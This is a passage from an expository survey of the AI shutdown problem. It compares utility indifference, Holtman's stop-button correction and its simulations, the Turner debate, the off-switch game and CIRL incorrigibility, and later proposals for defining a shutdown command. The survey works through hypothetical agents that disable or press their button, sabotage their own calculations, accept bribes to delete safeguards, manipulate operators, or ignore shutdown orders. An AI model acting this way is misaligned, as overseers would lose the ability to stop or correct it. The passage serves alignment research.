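A fixed list removes the agent's motive to tamper for gain, but it gives the agent no motive to protect the classifier. If deleting the code that checks for a press would free memory worth 0.1 to the agent's analysis, the agent deletes it. The deletion makes shutdown go badly, but the compensation term rises by the same amount and cancels the loss. Soares and colleagues' result about the machines and programs that the agent builds depends on the same cancellation.

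A fixed list also makes corrections harder. Suppose the operators add a second button and try to include it in the rule. The original list doesn't count a signal from the new button as a press, so the agent gets no compensation for a shutdown that follows it. The agent is in the same position as the one that faced an unlisted power cut, and it will resist the update if resisting is easy enough. An agent whose utility function refers to the classifier's current output would accept the new button, but it would also rewrite the rule to cancel out bad luck.

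Calculating the compensation separately for each observation avoids this dilemma, because the agent then gains nothing from how the rule classifies any particular observation, no matter who edits the rule. But the designers must then specify what the agent should expect after a press that it treats as no press, and the deal shows how much depends on that choice.

### The switch once the button is given

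Years after the online discussion of Soares and colleagues' paper, a commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, from the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the narrow problem of switching between two goals was already solved. The commenter had reinvented utility indifference and the correction for managing the news, and wondered why the book treated the problem as open.

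In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob are walking around London. Bob earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he reaches Tower Bridge. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If somebody presses it, Bob has to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead, and a device adjusts his payment for the difference in travel time from where he is standing. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10.

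Bob has no reason to press the button or to prevent a press. He also can't use the button to escape bad luck, because the payment depends on conditions at the time of the press. If a traffic jam puts him 50 minutes from the bridge, the device calculates the payment from 50 minutes, so a press leaves him no better off. Similarly, the formula for each observation keeps the coin at tails.

The claim is plausible for the commenter's version of the problem, in which the button already exists and everybody agrees on what counts as pressing it. The example doesn't distinguish between Alice pressing the button on purpose, Alice pressing it by bumping into something, and Bob taking the transmitter and pressing it himself, though only the first is a command from Alice for Bob to change course.

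Bob is also indifferent to whether the signal reaches him. If a tunnel with no radio reception would save him one minute, he takes it and earns another £1, and Alice can't redirect him while he is inside. A participant in the earlier discussion had raised a similar case, in which operators press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent that makes paperclips dismantles the arm for its metal, which prevents shutdown even though the agent has no interest in preventing it.

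Wentworth and Lorell's *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (2024) builds the intervention into the agent's structure. The agent contains two subagents, one pursuing the agent's normal goal and the other pursuing shutdown. If either objects to an action, the agent takes a default action instead. The first subagent always calculates with do(button = unpressed), and the second with do(button = pressed). Neither can expect to gain by influencing the button, because each treats the button's state as fixed.

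The proposal's goal is an agent that responds to the button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds other agents that behave the same way. For an agent that runs over many time steps, the proposal adds a subagent for each moment at which somebody could first press the button. This version has the same shortcomings as the original. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* notes that it is closely related to Taylor's earlier work on causal counterfactuals.

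The veto could stop the bad deal in some cases. If the payment depends on the button variable being unpressed, the subagent with the normal goal calculates a gain of 1 and wants to accept. The shutdown subagent predicts that the money will be lost, so it objects if the loss would make shutdown go worse. But in the original deal, the unit comes only from baseline utility, which the shutdown subagent has no reason to protect.

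## A signal on an input line: Holtman's stop button and Turner's objection

The list in Soares and colleagues' model sorts whole observations. Holtman, who published his design in 2019 and revised it in 2020, ties the event to something smaller, the state of one button as a sensor reports it. His agent acts over many time steps and gets a reward for each one. A piece of software called a sensor function reads the button, and the reading determines which reward applies:

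R = R_N, while the button reads "not pressed"

R = R_S + f, in the first step after a press

R = R_S, in every later step

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

R_N and R_S are the per-step counterparts of the baseline and shutdown utilities. V(R_N) is the total reward the agent could expect from this moment on if R_N applied permanently, and V(R_S) is the same total under R_S. The agent gets the difference once, when the press arrives.

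### The car factory

Holtman tested the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps and predicts its small world perfectly. In each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. People prefer petrol cars at first but gradually discover the drawbacks, and at the end of step 6 they press a button that means "stop making petrol cars". A petrol car earns the agent a reward of 2 before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car always earns 1.

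The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Lobbying means building one fewer car, a loss of 2. Each step of delay gains 10, because ten petrol cars are worth 20 and ten electric cars are worth 10.

Without the correction f, the agent lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect. If one lobbying action delays the button press by 0.2 steps, the agent lobbies once, just enough to push the press to the end of step 7. At 0.5 steps, it lobbies from the start. At 2 steps, it settles into alternating between lobbying and full production, and the people never press the button during the factory's life.

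The designers could try to remove the motive by hand, by raising the agent's reward for each electric car made after the press. With a reward of 2 per car, the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 it still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. The designers would need to find the exact reward before switching the agent on. If they waited until the press to choose it, the agent could lobby over the reward instead.

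With the correction, the agent itself calculates f, the amount needed to make up the difference between V(R_N) and V(R_S). In these simulations, each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before. With 19 steps left, V(R_N) is about 173 and V(R_S) about 86.5, so f is 86.5. The agent then expects 86.5 + 86.5 = 173 after a press, the same as if R_N had continued. At every lobbying power Holtman tried with the correction, from 0.2 to 5, the agent built petrol cars for six steps, didn't lobby, and switched to electric cars after the press.

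### What the agent compares

Holtman also tested Soares and colleagues' formula in the factory simulation. The agent can predict with certainty a press in the next step, so the expected value given no press is undefined, as it could be in Armstrong's scheme. Holtman's simulator set it to 0, and the agent lobbied.

Holtman's correction starts from the actual world, with the button down, and changes only the agent's reward function, so it doesn't need a world where the button wasn't pressed. It is a many-step version of the formula that compensates the agent separately for each observation, and it handles the coin and the arm similarly. In one simulation, the agent can gamble a step's production for either 20 cars or none, and a free mechanical arm presses the button after a loss. Soares and colleagues' agent gambles even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent is indifferent at 50% and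 gambles at 60%, as it would if there were no arm.

The agent still causes a false press whenever it loses the gamble, because the simulation offers no gamble without the arm. Holtman expects the agent not to build the arm if doing so uses up resources and the same gamble is available without it.

The car factory simulations can't show another weakness, because nobody in the factory reacts to an agent that ignores the button. The imaginary agent that keeps R_N has just ignored the button in front of the people who pressed it, and in the laboratory example this gave the agent a reason to prevent a press. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, a later paper by Holtman, refers to simulations of a related design in which people do react. The people in the agent's model physically attack it because their controls don't work in that model.

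Holtman found one more flaw while trying to prove that his correction works. Suppose the agent builds a device that halves electric car production whenever it detects an agent whose reward function is R_S alone. After a real press, the agent's reward function is still the full R, of which R_S is only a part, so the device does nothing. But the imaginary agent in the calculation of V(R_S) does have R_S alone, so the device cuts its total from 86.5 to about 43, which raises f to about 130. A press is now worth about 216 to the agent instead of 173.

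In the simulations, the agent built a sabotage device of this kind and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman calls the problem "virtual self-sabotage" because the damage happens only inside the agent's calculation. His fix gives the imaginary agent the full R as well, so that no detector can distinguish it from the real agent.

### When pressing the button pays

The correction compensates for the switch from R_N to R_S. Any other effect that pressing or disabling the button has on production still counts under R_N. The factory agent therefore left the button alone when interfering with it reduced a step's output by 1%, and pressed or disabled it when interfering increased that output by 1%.

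One per cent of a step's output is a tenth of a car, worth 0.2. The agent will disable the button for that amount and then make petrol cars for the rest of the run.

The designers must therefore ensure that interfering with the button always takes resources. Holtman thinks this is usually not very difficult, because they can build the agent and the button so that reaching the button takes substantial resources. He considers silent disabling the more dangerous of the two failures, and sketches a button that takes substantial resources to disable this way. A remote operations centre regularly sends the agent a message permitting it to keep using R_N, signed with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have. If the messages stop, the agent treats the silence as a press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from the centre.

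This arrangement also changes what counts as the event. A cut cable prevents an ordinary button's press from being detected, but with the permission message the cut itself registers as a press, and the factory stops unnecessarily. That is usually the better error for a machine that might be dangerous.

But the agent has little reason to protect the button. In another simulation, a physical process will destroy the agent's ability to make electric cars in step 10, and the agent can prevent this in step 3 by giving up one car. The agent with the correction doesn't do so, and later stands idle. Holtman adds a large penalty that applies whenever an agent following R_S would earn less than a set minimum, and the agent then gives up the car. As far as one can tell from the formula, a broken button doesn't trigger the penalty, because an agent that already follows R_S earns just as much with a broken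 button as with a working one.

The switch between rewards is also vulnerable to bribes. Holtman puts the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can change it but normally has no reason to. He then imagines a cat that offers the agent petrol cars in exchange for deleting the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and afterwards it lobbies for delay. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warns against making the penalty much larger, because the agent would then divert resources to guarding its reward function against giant meteorites.

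### The rock on the button

All of these results depend on Holtman's assumption that the sensors work. In a 2021 online discussion, Alex Turner, who has studied power-seeking in AI agents, argued that this assumption left out the difficult part of the problem.

Turner read the result as showing only that an agent will be indifferent to a "button pressed" event if the environment is known and the designers understand the agent's ontology well enough to find that event in its world model. He objected that nobody knows how to robustly pick out things in an advanced agent's model, and that the paper should have stated its assumption that designers can. He granted that a toy model can be an advance without solving this problem. He also said that he had read only the first few pages and wasn't judging the paper's overall contribution.

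Holtman called the objection "deeply misleading". Engineers routinely identify simple on-off signals such as stop buttons, in learned models as well as hand-written ones.

Turner accepted this for existing systems, but asked what the signal would mean to a more general agent. If the off-switch is a channel that delivers a 0 or a 1 at each time step, it delivers a 1 both when a person presses the button and when a rock falls on it. Turner asked how AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations, would tell these cases apart. Turner added that a real advanced system would probably be much messier than AIXI, which at least has an explicit utility function.

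Holtman replied that his agent doesn't need to tell whether a human or a rock pressed the button, because any press is supposed to stop it, whatever the cause. He didn't trust a learned "human or rock" classifier to work in every possible emergency, and preferred to accept that a stray rock will sometimes stop the agent.

Holtman has the better argument about the rock. A classifier can let a rock stop the factory, or it can mistake a real command for a rock. The second mistake is more serious, and it is most likely in an emergency, when somebody might press the button with a broom handle because the room is on fire. Without a classifier, nothing between the button and the agent can block a press.

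Two problems remain. First, if a rock falls on the factory's button at the end of step 3, the agent switches to electric cars three steps early, and people get 30 electric cars instead of the 30 petrol cars they still wanted. Like the laboratory agent with its faulty sensor, it wouldn't give up anything to clear the shelf above the button. Second, because every cause of a press counts, the agent may have a reason to bring about any of them. If knocking the rock off the shelf raised a step's output by 1%, the agent would be as willing to do that as to press the button directly.

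Turner's example can also be reversed, so that the rock lands on the cable and an operator's press never reaches the agent. Defining the event as "any press for any reason" doesn't help here, since the channel carries a 0. The permission message does help, because a broken line then counts as a press. Holtman's position is strongest when he combines a broad event with a signal that has to keep arriving for the agent to continue.

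### One labelled input in a learned model

Turner also makes a wider claim, which doesn't depend on the example of rocks, that designers can't reliably find things in an agent's model. A learned model may contain nothing labelled "button". *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, from the same year as the exchange, describes how Holtman would keep the signal identifiable.

The design separates the real world from a "planning world" that the agent constructs. The agent records what it observed, what it did and what happened next, and a learning system turns the record into a predictor. The agent uses the predictor to try out plans in the planning world, then takes the best action in the real one. In the real world, pressing the stop button makes the agent do nothing from then on. The designers leave this rule out of the planning world, so a press there doesn't stop the agent from working.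 The agent therefore has no direct reason to prevent a press, and the designers don't need a compensation term.

The paper then extends the button to an input terminal, through which people can send the agent a new reward function. An emergency button on the terminal could send one that they prepared earlier. In the model, the designers divide the environment into one variable for the digital signal from the terminal, exactly as the agent's computer receives it, and another for everything else, including the physical terminal. The agent keeps separate records and learns a separate predictor for each variable. Nobody has to search the learned model for the signal, because the designers gave it its own variable before learning began.

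A naive agent with such a terminal is dangerous. If it can either make ten paperclips or use its machinery to enter a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step, it would fight the people guarding the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. Holtman's safer agent scores every future step in the planning world by the reward function that the terminal supplies now. It gains nothing by entering a different one later, so it makes the paperclips.

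Real agents see the world only through sensors, and their models may store it in a format that nobody can read. The paper therefore proposes a pair of functions. One extracts a list of sensor readings from the real world, and the other extracts the corresponding predicted readings from the model's internal state. The learning system is acceptable only if the two lists approximately agree, both now and one step later, for every world state and action. The rest of the model can remain almost a black box. The paper uses the list for the readings that the agent's reward depends on, but a stop signal could also have a fixed place in it.

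This answers part of Turner's objection. The designers require the learned model to output certain readings in a form they chose, so they don't have to look for a concept of "shutdown" inside it. But the method doesn't show them whether a finger or a rock caused a reading. Searching the learned model for a latent variable that stands for the press would be a different method, one that tries to identify the cause.

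### Testing the signal

The two lists must agree for every state and every action, but the agent's record covers only what has happened. A model that is just a table of recorded events would match the record perfectly, but it would ignore the agent's choice of action and so be useless for planning. According to the paper, a preference for compact models, together with some random exploration, should rule out such tables in most cases. Its appendix includes the caveat that testing every combination is impossible in a complex enough environment.

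In the exchange with Turner, Holtman proposed testing a learned model under the conditions in which the agent will work, then making sure those conditions never change. Turner replied that people might not survive testing a very capable agent this way. He also asked how anyone could hold the conditions fixed: "Is that like, pausing the world forever?"

Holtman thought the remark about survival was close to a tautology, and answered the second point with the example of a paperclip factory. The operators have to freeze only the inside of the building, not the whole world. They keep the agent in, and keep crazy people and radically new technologies out. To keep the agent in, he suggested physical barriers, overseers who are willing to use a kill switch, automatic interlocks, and a design that gives the agent less reason to leave. Holtman, who had worked in safety engineering, said the field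 progresses by adding such layers, none of them perfect.

Turner's point about survival has more substance than Holtman allowed. To show whether an agent will leave its button alone, a test must give the agent a real opportunity to interfere with it. If a very capable agent fails, the test could itself be the accident it was meant to prevent. Weaker tests are safer, but they don't show how the agent behaves when it has more options. The agent can also move outside the tested conditions just by doing its job, for example by designing a machine that wasn't in the factory during the tests.

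Holtman can reply that any other method of stopping the agent would also need testing, and that a single on-off signal is easier to test than a model of what people want. But he acknowledges that the operators can never be completely certain that they will contain the agent and keep disturbances out.

Holtman and Turner were closer on the hardest case than the tone of their exchange suggests. Turner distinguished existing agents from very capable ones and conceded Holtman's point about existing agents. Holtman conceded part of Turner's objection about very capable ones. If a system rebuilds its entire way of reasoning, so that its designers would have to translate the button into a new ontology, he advised against building it, "barring massive breakthroughs".

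### The hardware around the signal

Even when the model identifies the signal correctly, the agent is indifferent only to the signal, not to the terminal that carries it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that the safer agent with an input terminal still values the terminal's atoms as spare parts or as scrap metal for paperclips. The paper recommends putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of parts and scrap close by, so that taking the terminal apart is never the easiest way to get them. This works only if the agent's learned model captures both the terminal's distance and the nearby supply.

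The computer that receives the signal is also at risk. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the agent's input registers, the small memory cells where incoming data arrive. A reward function tied to those registers rewards a high number there, whether or not any paperclips exist. The agent could make paperclips, alter the sensor, or write a high number into the registers. To reach the registers, it might move other components out of the way, including those running the software that checks the stop button. It would then have destroyed its stop button as a side effect.

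Holtman's first defence is to cap the reward per step slightly above what honest production could achieve, which limits what the agent can gain by cheating. Let B be the most reward the agent could ever collect under this cap. The designers then surround the sensor and the computer with alarm sensors, and subtract 200 × B if anything enters. A plan with a 99% chance of getting past the alarms could gain at most B, while the 1% chance of setting them off lowers its expected value by 2 × B, so the agent doesn't try it.

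In case an agent finds an easy way to fool the alarms completely, the paper proposes a decoy button. Pressing it is worth more than B, and the alarms around it carry a smaller penalty than the ones around the computer. An agent that has learned to fool alarms and has limited resources should go for the decoy first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. Since the planning world leaves out this shutdown, the agent has no reason to disable the shutdown beforehand.

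None of these measures removes the agent's indirect reasons to control the button. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and could get more of them by threatening to kill people who refuse to help. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threat works better when they can't reach the stop button, so it will block access to the button first. It will do this even though it has identified the signal correctly and gains nothing from the button itself. Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block it. If the agent's model also predicts that they will always press it in time, the agent has no reason to try.

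## The human's decision as the event

Holtman's agent stops for any button press, whether a person or a falling rock caused it. Other researchers treat the press as a sign of what matters, a person's decision that the agent should stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when such a decision gives an agent a reason to leave its off-switch alone without any compensation term.

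### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for the human, and it has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's goal is whatever is good for the human, but it knows only a probability for each value the action might have for her.

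Suppose the laboratory agent is considering an overnight experiment. It estimates a 70% chance that the experiment is worth 100 to the operators and a 30% chance that it is worth −100, because it would use up a sample they need. Running it immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. If the agent waits, operators who know about the sample will stop the harmful experiment and allow the useful one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Disabling the button would therefore reduce the expected value by 30.

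If the operators are replaced with a book that falls on the button on 30% of nights, whether or not the experiment is harmful, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the agent disables the button. The chance of a press is 30% in both cases, but only the operators' press depends on whether the experiment is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same contrast between a human and lightning. They show that an agent that models the human as a random process never does better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options, and they compare this result to the indifference described by Soares and colleagues.

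"The Off-Switch Game" proves that waiting for the human's decision is never the worse choice for the agent if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is good for her. Waiting is strictly the best choice if the agent also thinks that the action could be good or bad for her. The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the value a decision-maker can expect.

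Such an agent wants the operators to be able to stop it, so it isn't indifferent to the press. It would give up as much as 30 to repair a broken button, whereas an agent with a compensation term would give up nothing.

### How reliable the operator has to be

Suppose the laboratory's operators make the wrong decision with probability e, whether or not the experiment is useful. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 100 − 0.3 × e × 100 = 70 − 100e, which is more than 40 only if e is below 30%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the agent waits only if the operators are less likely to be wrong than it is. If it were 99% sure that the experiment was useful, it would wait only for operators who made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

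Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E(slope) − |μ| × Pr(correction)

Δ is what the agent gains by waiting instead of taking its next best option. The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value to her rises. A correction is a human decision that overrides the agent's best guess. If the human's choices don't depend on the action's value, the slope is 0, and an agent that expects the action to be either good or bad for her only loses by waiting.

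Some agents should therefore not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a related result by Milli and colleagues, that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human can serve her better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following her literal orders.

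Making the agent less sure of itself strengthens its reason to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. In the calculations of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point reduced the value, and the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

The operators' decision also loses its value if the agent can get the same information elsewhere. If the sample's label shows whether anybody needs it, the agent can disable the button, read the label and then decide. Operators who make mistakes 1% of the time are then worse than having no operators. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A commenter on the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a more worrying version, in which the agent has finished learning and is wrong. An agent convinced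 that somebody loves vanilla ice cream may treat a request for chocolate as a failure to admit the truth. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, and that even an agent that does might not learn people's actual preferences.

### A mistake the operator cannot correct

Ryan Carey examined agents with faulty models in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a human's reward and learns about that reward from her behaviour. The off-switch game is a simple case of CIRL.

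In Carey's example, the human's values depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only she knows. A safe action is worth 1 to her, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The agent doesn't know that such an error is possible.

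The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected result. Even if the human got 2 in all the other cases, those would contribute only 1.9, so the average is negative and she would do better without the agent.

Carey then gives the human a chance to order a shutdown after the agent has taken the risky action but before the harm occurs. This doesn't help, because the faulty agent calculates that continuing is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1, while stopping is worth 0. The order is evidence about θ, but nothing the agent could learn about θ would make stopping the better choice. In its model, the human also chooses at random less than 1% of the time, so the order looks to the agent like one of these random choices.

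| Design | What the faulty agent does | Human's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative whatever she does |
| The programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 with a suitable strategy |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the agent can avoid the stage where orders arrive | Avoids that stage | Negative whatever she does |
| Hard-coded obedience and a large reward for shutdown | Shuts down, as a correct agent also does | 0 |

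The figure of 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent does anything else. In 90% of cases the agent is correct and follows the recommendation, which is worth 1. In the rest it is faulty and shuts down, which is worth 0.

In another of Carey's examples, the agent misrecords the command itself. Milli and colleagues had proposed an agent that follows human orders for a trial period, checks whether its model would have predicted them, and defers permanently if not. Carey imagines such an agent with a model that treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. The human always orders the good one. The agent records only that she ordered "the action", concludes that its model predicts her perfectly, and performs the bad one from then on. If the good action is shutting down, the agent can pass its own check and then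 ignore every shutdown order.

Carey concludes that designers should want a small, simple shutdown module, ideally one whose code they can formally verify, that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had advised designers to represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, but Carey argues that this would require an agent uncertain about everything that could matter, which makes the calculations intractable. Carey's argument is persuasive for a switch of last resort, because people want an off-switch mainly for cases where something in the system has gone wrong, and an agent is most likely to misread a decision in those cases. But such a module doesn't remove the agent's motive to avoid it, as the third row of the table shows.

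### A variable for the instruction

In *Human Control*, Carey and Tom Everitt separate the human's instruction from the agent's response to it. Their model has five main variables in a causal chain. The agent makes a first decision, the human gives an instruction H, the agent makes a second decision, the system shuts down or doesn't, and the human receives some utility. H = 0 means the human has asked the system to shut down. The shutdown variable covers any other agents the system has created, so an agent that stops while its helpers continue has not shut down.

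Unlike Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Carey and Everitt don't assume that the human is rational or nearly so. They define three conditions instead:

- *Vigilance.* The human asks for shutdown whenever the information she has implies that shutting down would be better for her than letting the agent continue. She may also ask when it isn't necessary.
- *Obedience.* If an intervention sets H to 0, the system shuts down with certainty.
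- *Caution.* Shutting the system down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would have no reason to ask.

An agent that meets all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that responsiveness to people doesn't in general guarantee that an agent benefits them, and that an agent can benefit people without being responsive.

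Carey and Everitt then ask when utility indifference produces such an agent. They use a shutdown utility that subtracts a penalty k if the system fails to shut down, and they need four assumptions:

1. Any first decision that is best for the baseline utility, assuming that no shutdown request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such decision, the agent can still obey.
3. Under every policy the agent could follow, each instruction has a probability above 0.
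4. Under every policy, shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0 for the human.

If k is large enough, the agent meets a weaker version of the three conditions, in which it obeys every request that has nonzero probability in the model.

### Instructions with no probability

The third assumption is needed partly to keep the compensation term defined. If the agent considers a request impossible, the shutdown half of the term is undefined, just as the baseline half was in Holtman's simulator, where a press was certain.

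An agent weighs the penalty k by the probability that a shutdown request will come and that it will not shut down. In the proof, k must be more than 2ζ divided by that probability, where ζ is the size of the largest baseline utility at stake. If ζ is 100 and the probability is one in a million, k must be over 200 million. If the probability is 0, no penalty is large enough.

An agent with this failure can still satisfy the weak form of obedience, which requires a probability of 0 that a request comes and the system keeps running. An agent that rules out requests satisfies this automatically. Suppose the laboratory's operators have never stopped the agent on a Sunday, and its model has learned that they never will. The agent counts as weakly obedient on Sundays even if it would keep running when somebody came in and told it to stop.

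The designers' choice of event affects whether the assumption can hold. If H is the signal on a wire, an agent can make a request impossible by cutting the wire. If H is the operator's request, she can still make one after the agent cuts the wire, so the agent could rule out requests only by controlling her, for example by keeping her unconscious.

Carey and Everitt show that Taylor's causal version of indifference needs no such assumption. It adds the expected baseline utility under do(H = 1) to the expected shutdown utility under do(H = 0). The agent therefore plans for a Sunday request no matter how unlikely it thinks one is, which makes it obedient in the full sense. This version also requires only that some obedient policy exists, so the agent has a reason not to build helpers that ignore orders. It still assumes that the human stays vigilant.

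### Obeying an operator after manipulating her

Carey and Everitt's counterexample in Appendix F.1 shows what happens when that assumption fails. An agent first decides whether to manipulate a human operator and later whether to shut down. The operator is equally likely to want a shutdown or not. If the agent doesn't manipulate her, she asks for one exactly when she wants one, but if it does, she may want one and not ask. The agent's baseline reward is higher if it manipulates her.

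Utility indifference removes any reason to manipulate the operator to avoid shutdown, but it leaves this separate reward for manipulation in place. The agent manipulates her and then does what she says. When she wants a shutdown but doesn't ask for it, she gets −4. Her average over all cases is −1/4, which is worse than the 0 she would get by shutting the system down at the start. Taylor's version chooses the same policy. Both agents obey her, so the failure lies entirely in what she says.

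An agent that tries to learn the operator's values can fail in a different way. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, the operator wants one of three things and reports which. The agent expects its manipulation to shift her report by one place, so it manipulates her and then undoes the expected shift when it interprets her report. If its model of her is right, her payoff is slightly more than 2/3 on average. If manipulation has no effect on her reports, the agent turns an accurate report into a wrong one and her payoff is −2/3. An agent that leaves her alone and does what she says gets her 2/3 in both cases.

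An operator counts as vigilant if she requests shutdown when she should, whether or not she decides freely. Carey and Everitt note that an agent meeting all their conditions could manipulate her into being vigilant, or could cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect on her is good enough.

### From a button to a request

Thorstad (2026) leaves out the shutdown button and asks for an agent that meets three conditions relative to a set of circumstances C. The agent shuts down in C when requested, doesn't try to prevent shutdown requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad is most concerned with circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

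This definition covers commands that a list of buttons would miss, such as a shout or a message. Unlike the usual definition, it also allows the agent to cause shutdown requests. Thorstad sees nothing clearly wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

Thorstad illustrates the idea with his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but once told to drop it, it prefers to do so. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem concerns unconditional preferences, like the first. He therefore adds a stage at which a human may request shutdown before the agent chooses whether to interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that cares about human preferences can then distinguish between interfering after a request and interfering without one. One of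 Thornley's six conditions rules out this distinction.

The added stage comes before the agent's choice, so it doesn't cover what the agent may already have done to make a request less likely. Thorstad's second condition forbids this but doesn't give the agent a motive to comply. His three conditions also don't specify who may make a request, what counts as one, or who decides whether the circumstances belong to C. The last omission matters most when the agent and the operators disagree. An agent with a mistaken plan is likely to believe that the plan is harmless, and it will then conclude that it isn't in C.

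### The command inside each act

A formal alternative includes shutdown in the description of each act. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, write each act as a pair [a, x], where x is what the agent does about its task, and a is 1 if it shuts down and 0 if it doesn't. A separate variable, a*, records what the human has commanded. When a* = 1, the agent should never prefer an act with a = 0, and when a* = 0, it should never prefer to cause a shutdown. Its preferences about the task and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

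The last requirement means that the utility of [a, x] is a sum of two parts, one for shutdown and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the agent can meet all the requirements only if the part for shutdown depends on a*. This part could, for example, be a bonus γ that the agent gets whenever a matches the command.

This is easy to write down but hard to learn from examples of human choices. If the examples leave out a*, the agent learns whichever preference is more common, so if people chose shutdown in most of them, the agent will try to cause its own shutdown.

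A γ chosen by hand can also fail to make the agent comply. Suppose γ is 50 and each task is worth 20. If evading a shutdown command lets the agent finish one task, it would gain 20 and lose 50, so it complies. If evading lets it finish three tasks, it would gain 60 and lose 50, so it evades. An infinite γ would prevent this, but then every act that matches the command has infinite utility, and the agent can't tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

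Benavoli and colleagues solve this with a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares acts by whether they match the command and considers the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command. This ranking gives the agent a definite preference for complying, whereas a compensation term leaves it indifferent, so that any small gain can change its choice.

But the model takes a* as given. The human sends it, the agent receives it, and the version that allows for human mistakes allows them only in the task. Benavoli and colleagues defend this by arguing that "shut down when told" is a relatively clear instruction. They also concede that they have not dealt with time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to be able to manipulate its button later.

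The strict ranking also makes any doubt about the command more important. If the agent thinks there is a 49% chance that the human has commanded a shutdown, continuing has a 51% chance of matching the command, so the agent continues. If it thinks the chance is 51%, it stops. The value of the task can't affect this choice, which depends entirely on how the agent estimates a*.

### Four presses

The proposals differ on which button presses count as a command. The table compares three definitions of the shutdown event on four cases in which the button goes down and the signal arrives.

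| Who or what presses | Any signal | Any physical press by a human | An authorised person's free decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator acting freely | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| An operator whom the agent has persuaded | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count if the agent lied or applied pressure; arguably counts if it gave an honest warning |
| An unauthorised stranger | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
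| A falling object | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Defining the shutdown event as a human press instead of a signal rules out some false presses, and defining it as a free decision rules out more, but each step requires the agent to know more. A signal is a sensor reading. To recognise a human press, the agent needs a reliable way to tell a person from a rock, and Holtman didn't trust any learned classifier to provide one. A free decision is a latent variable that no sensor measures.

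According to *Human Control*, when an agent using utility indifference is unsure whether the human gave the instruction, its second decision maximises a mixture of baseline and shutdown utility, weighted by its belief that the human did. Suppose an operator presses the laboratory agent's button, and the agent assigns probability q to the press being a free decision. If it was, stopping has utility 10 and carrying on has utility 0. If it wasn't, stopping has utility 0 and finishing the analysis has utility 100. The expected utility is 10q for stopping and 100 × (1 − q) for carrying on, so the agent stops only if q is above about 91%.

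Replacing the 10 for stopping with a penalty of 1,000 for carrying on after a real command changes the threshold to about 9%. The designers can therefore make the agent stop on weak evidence, but it will then also stop for most strangers, so they lose most of the benefit of the narrow definition.

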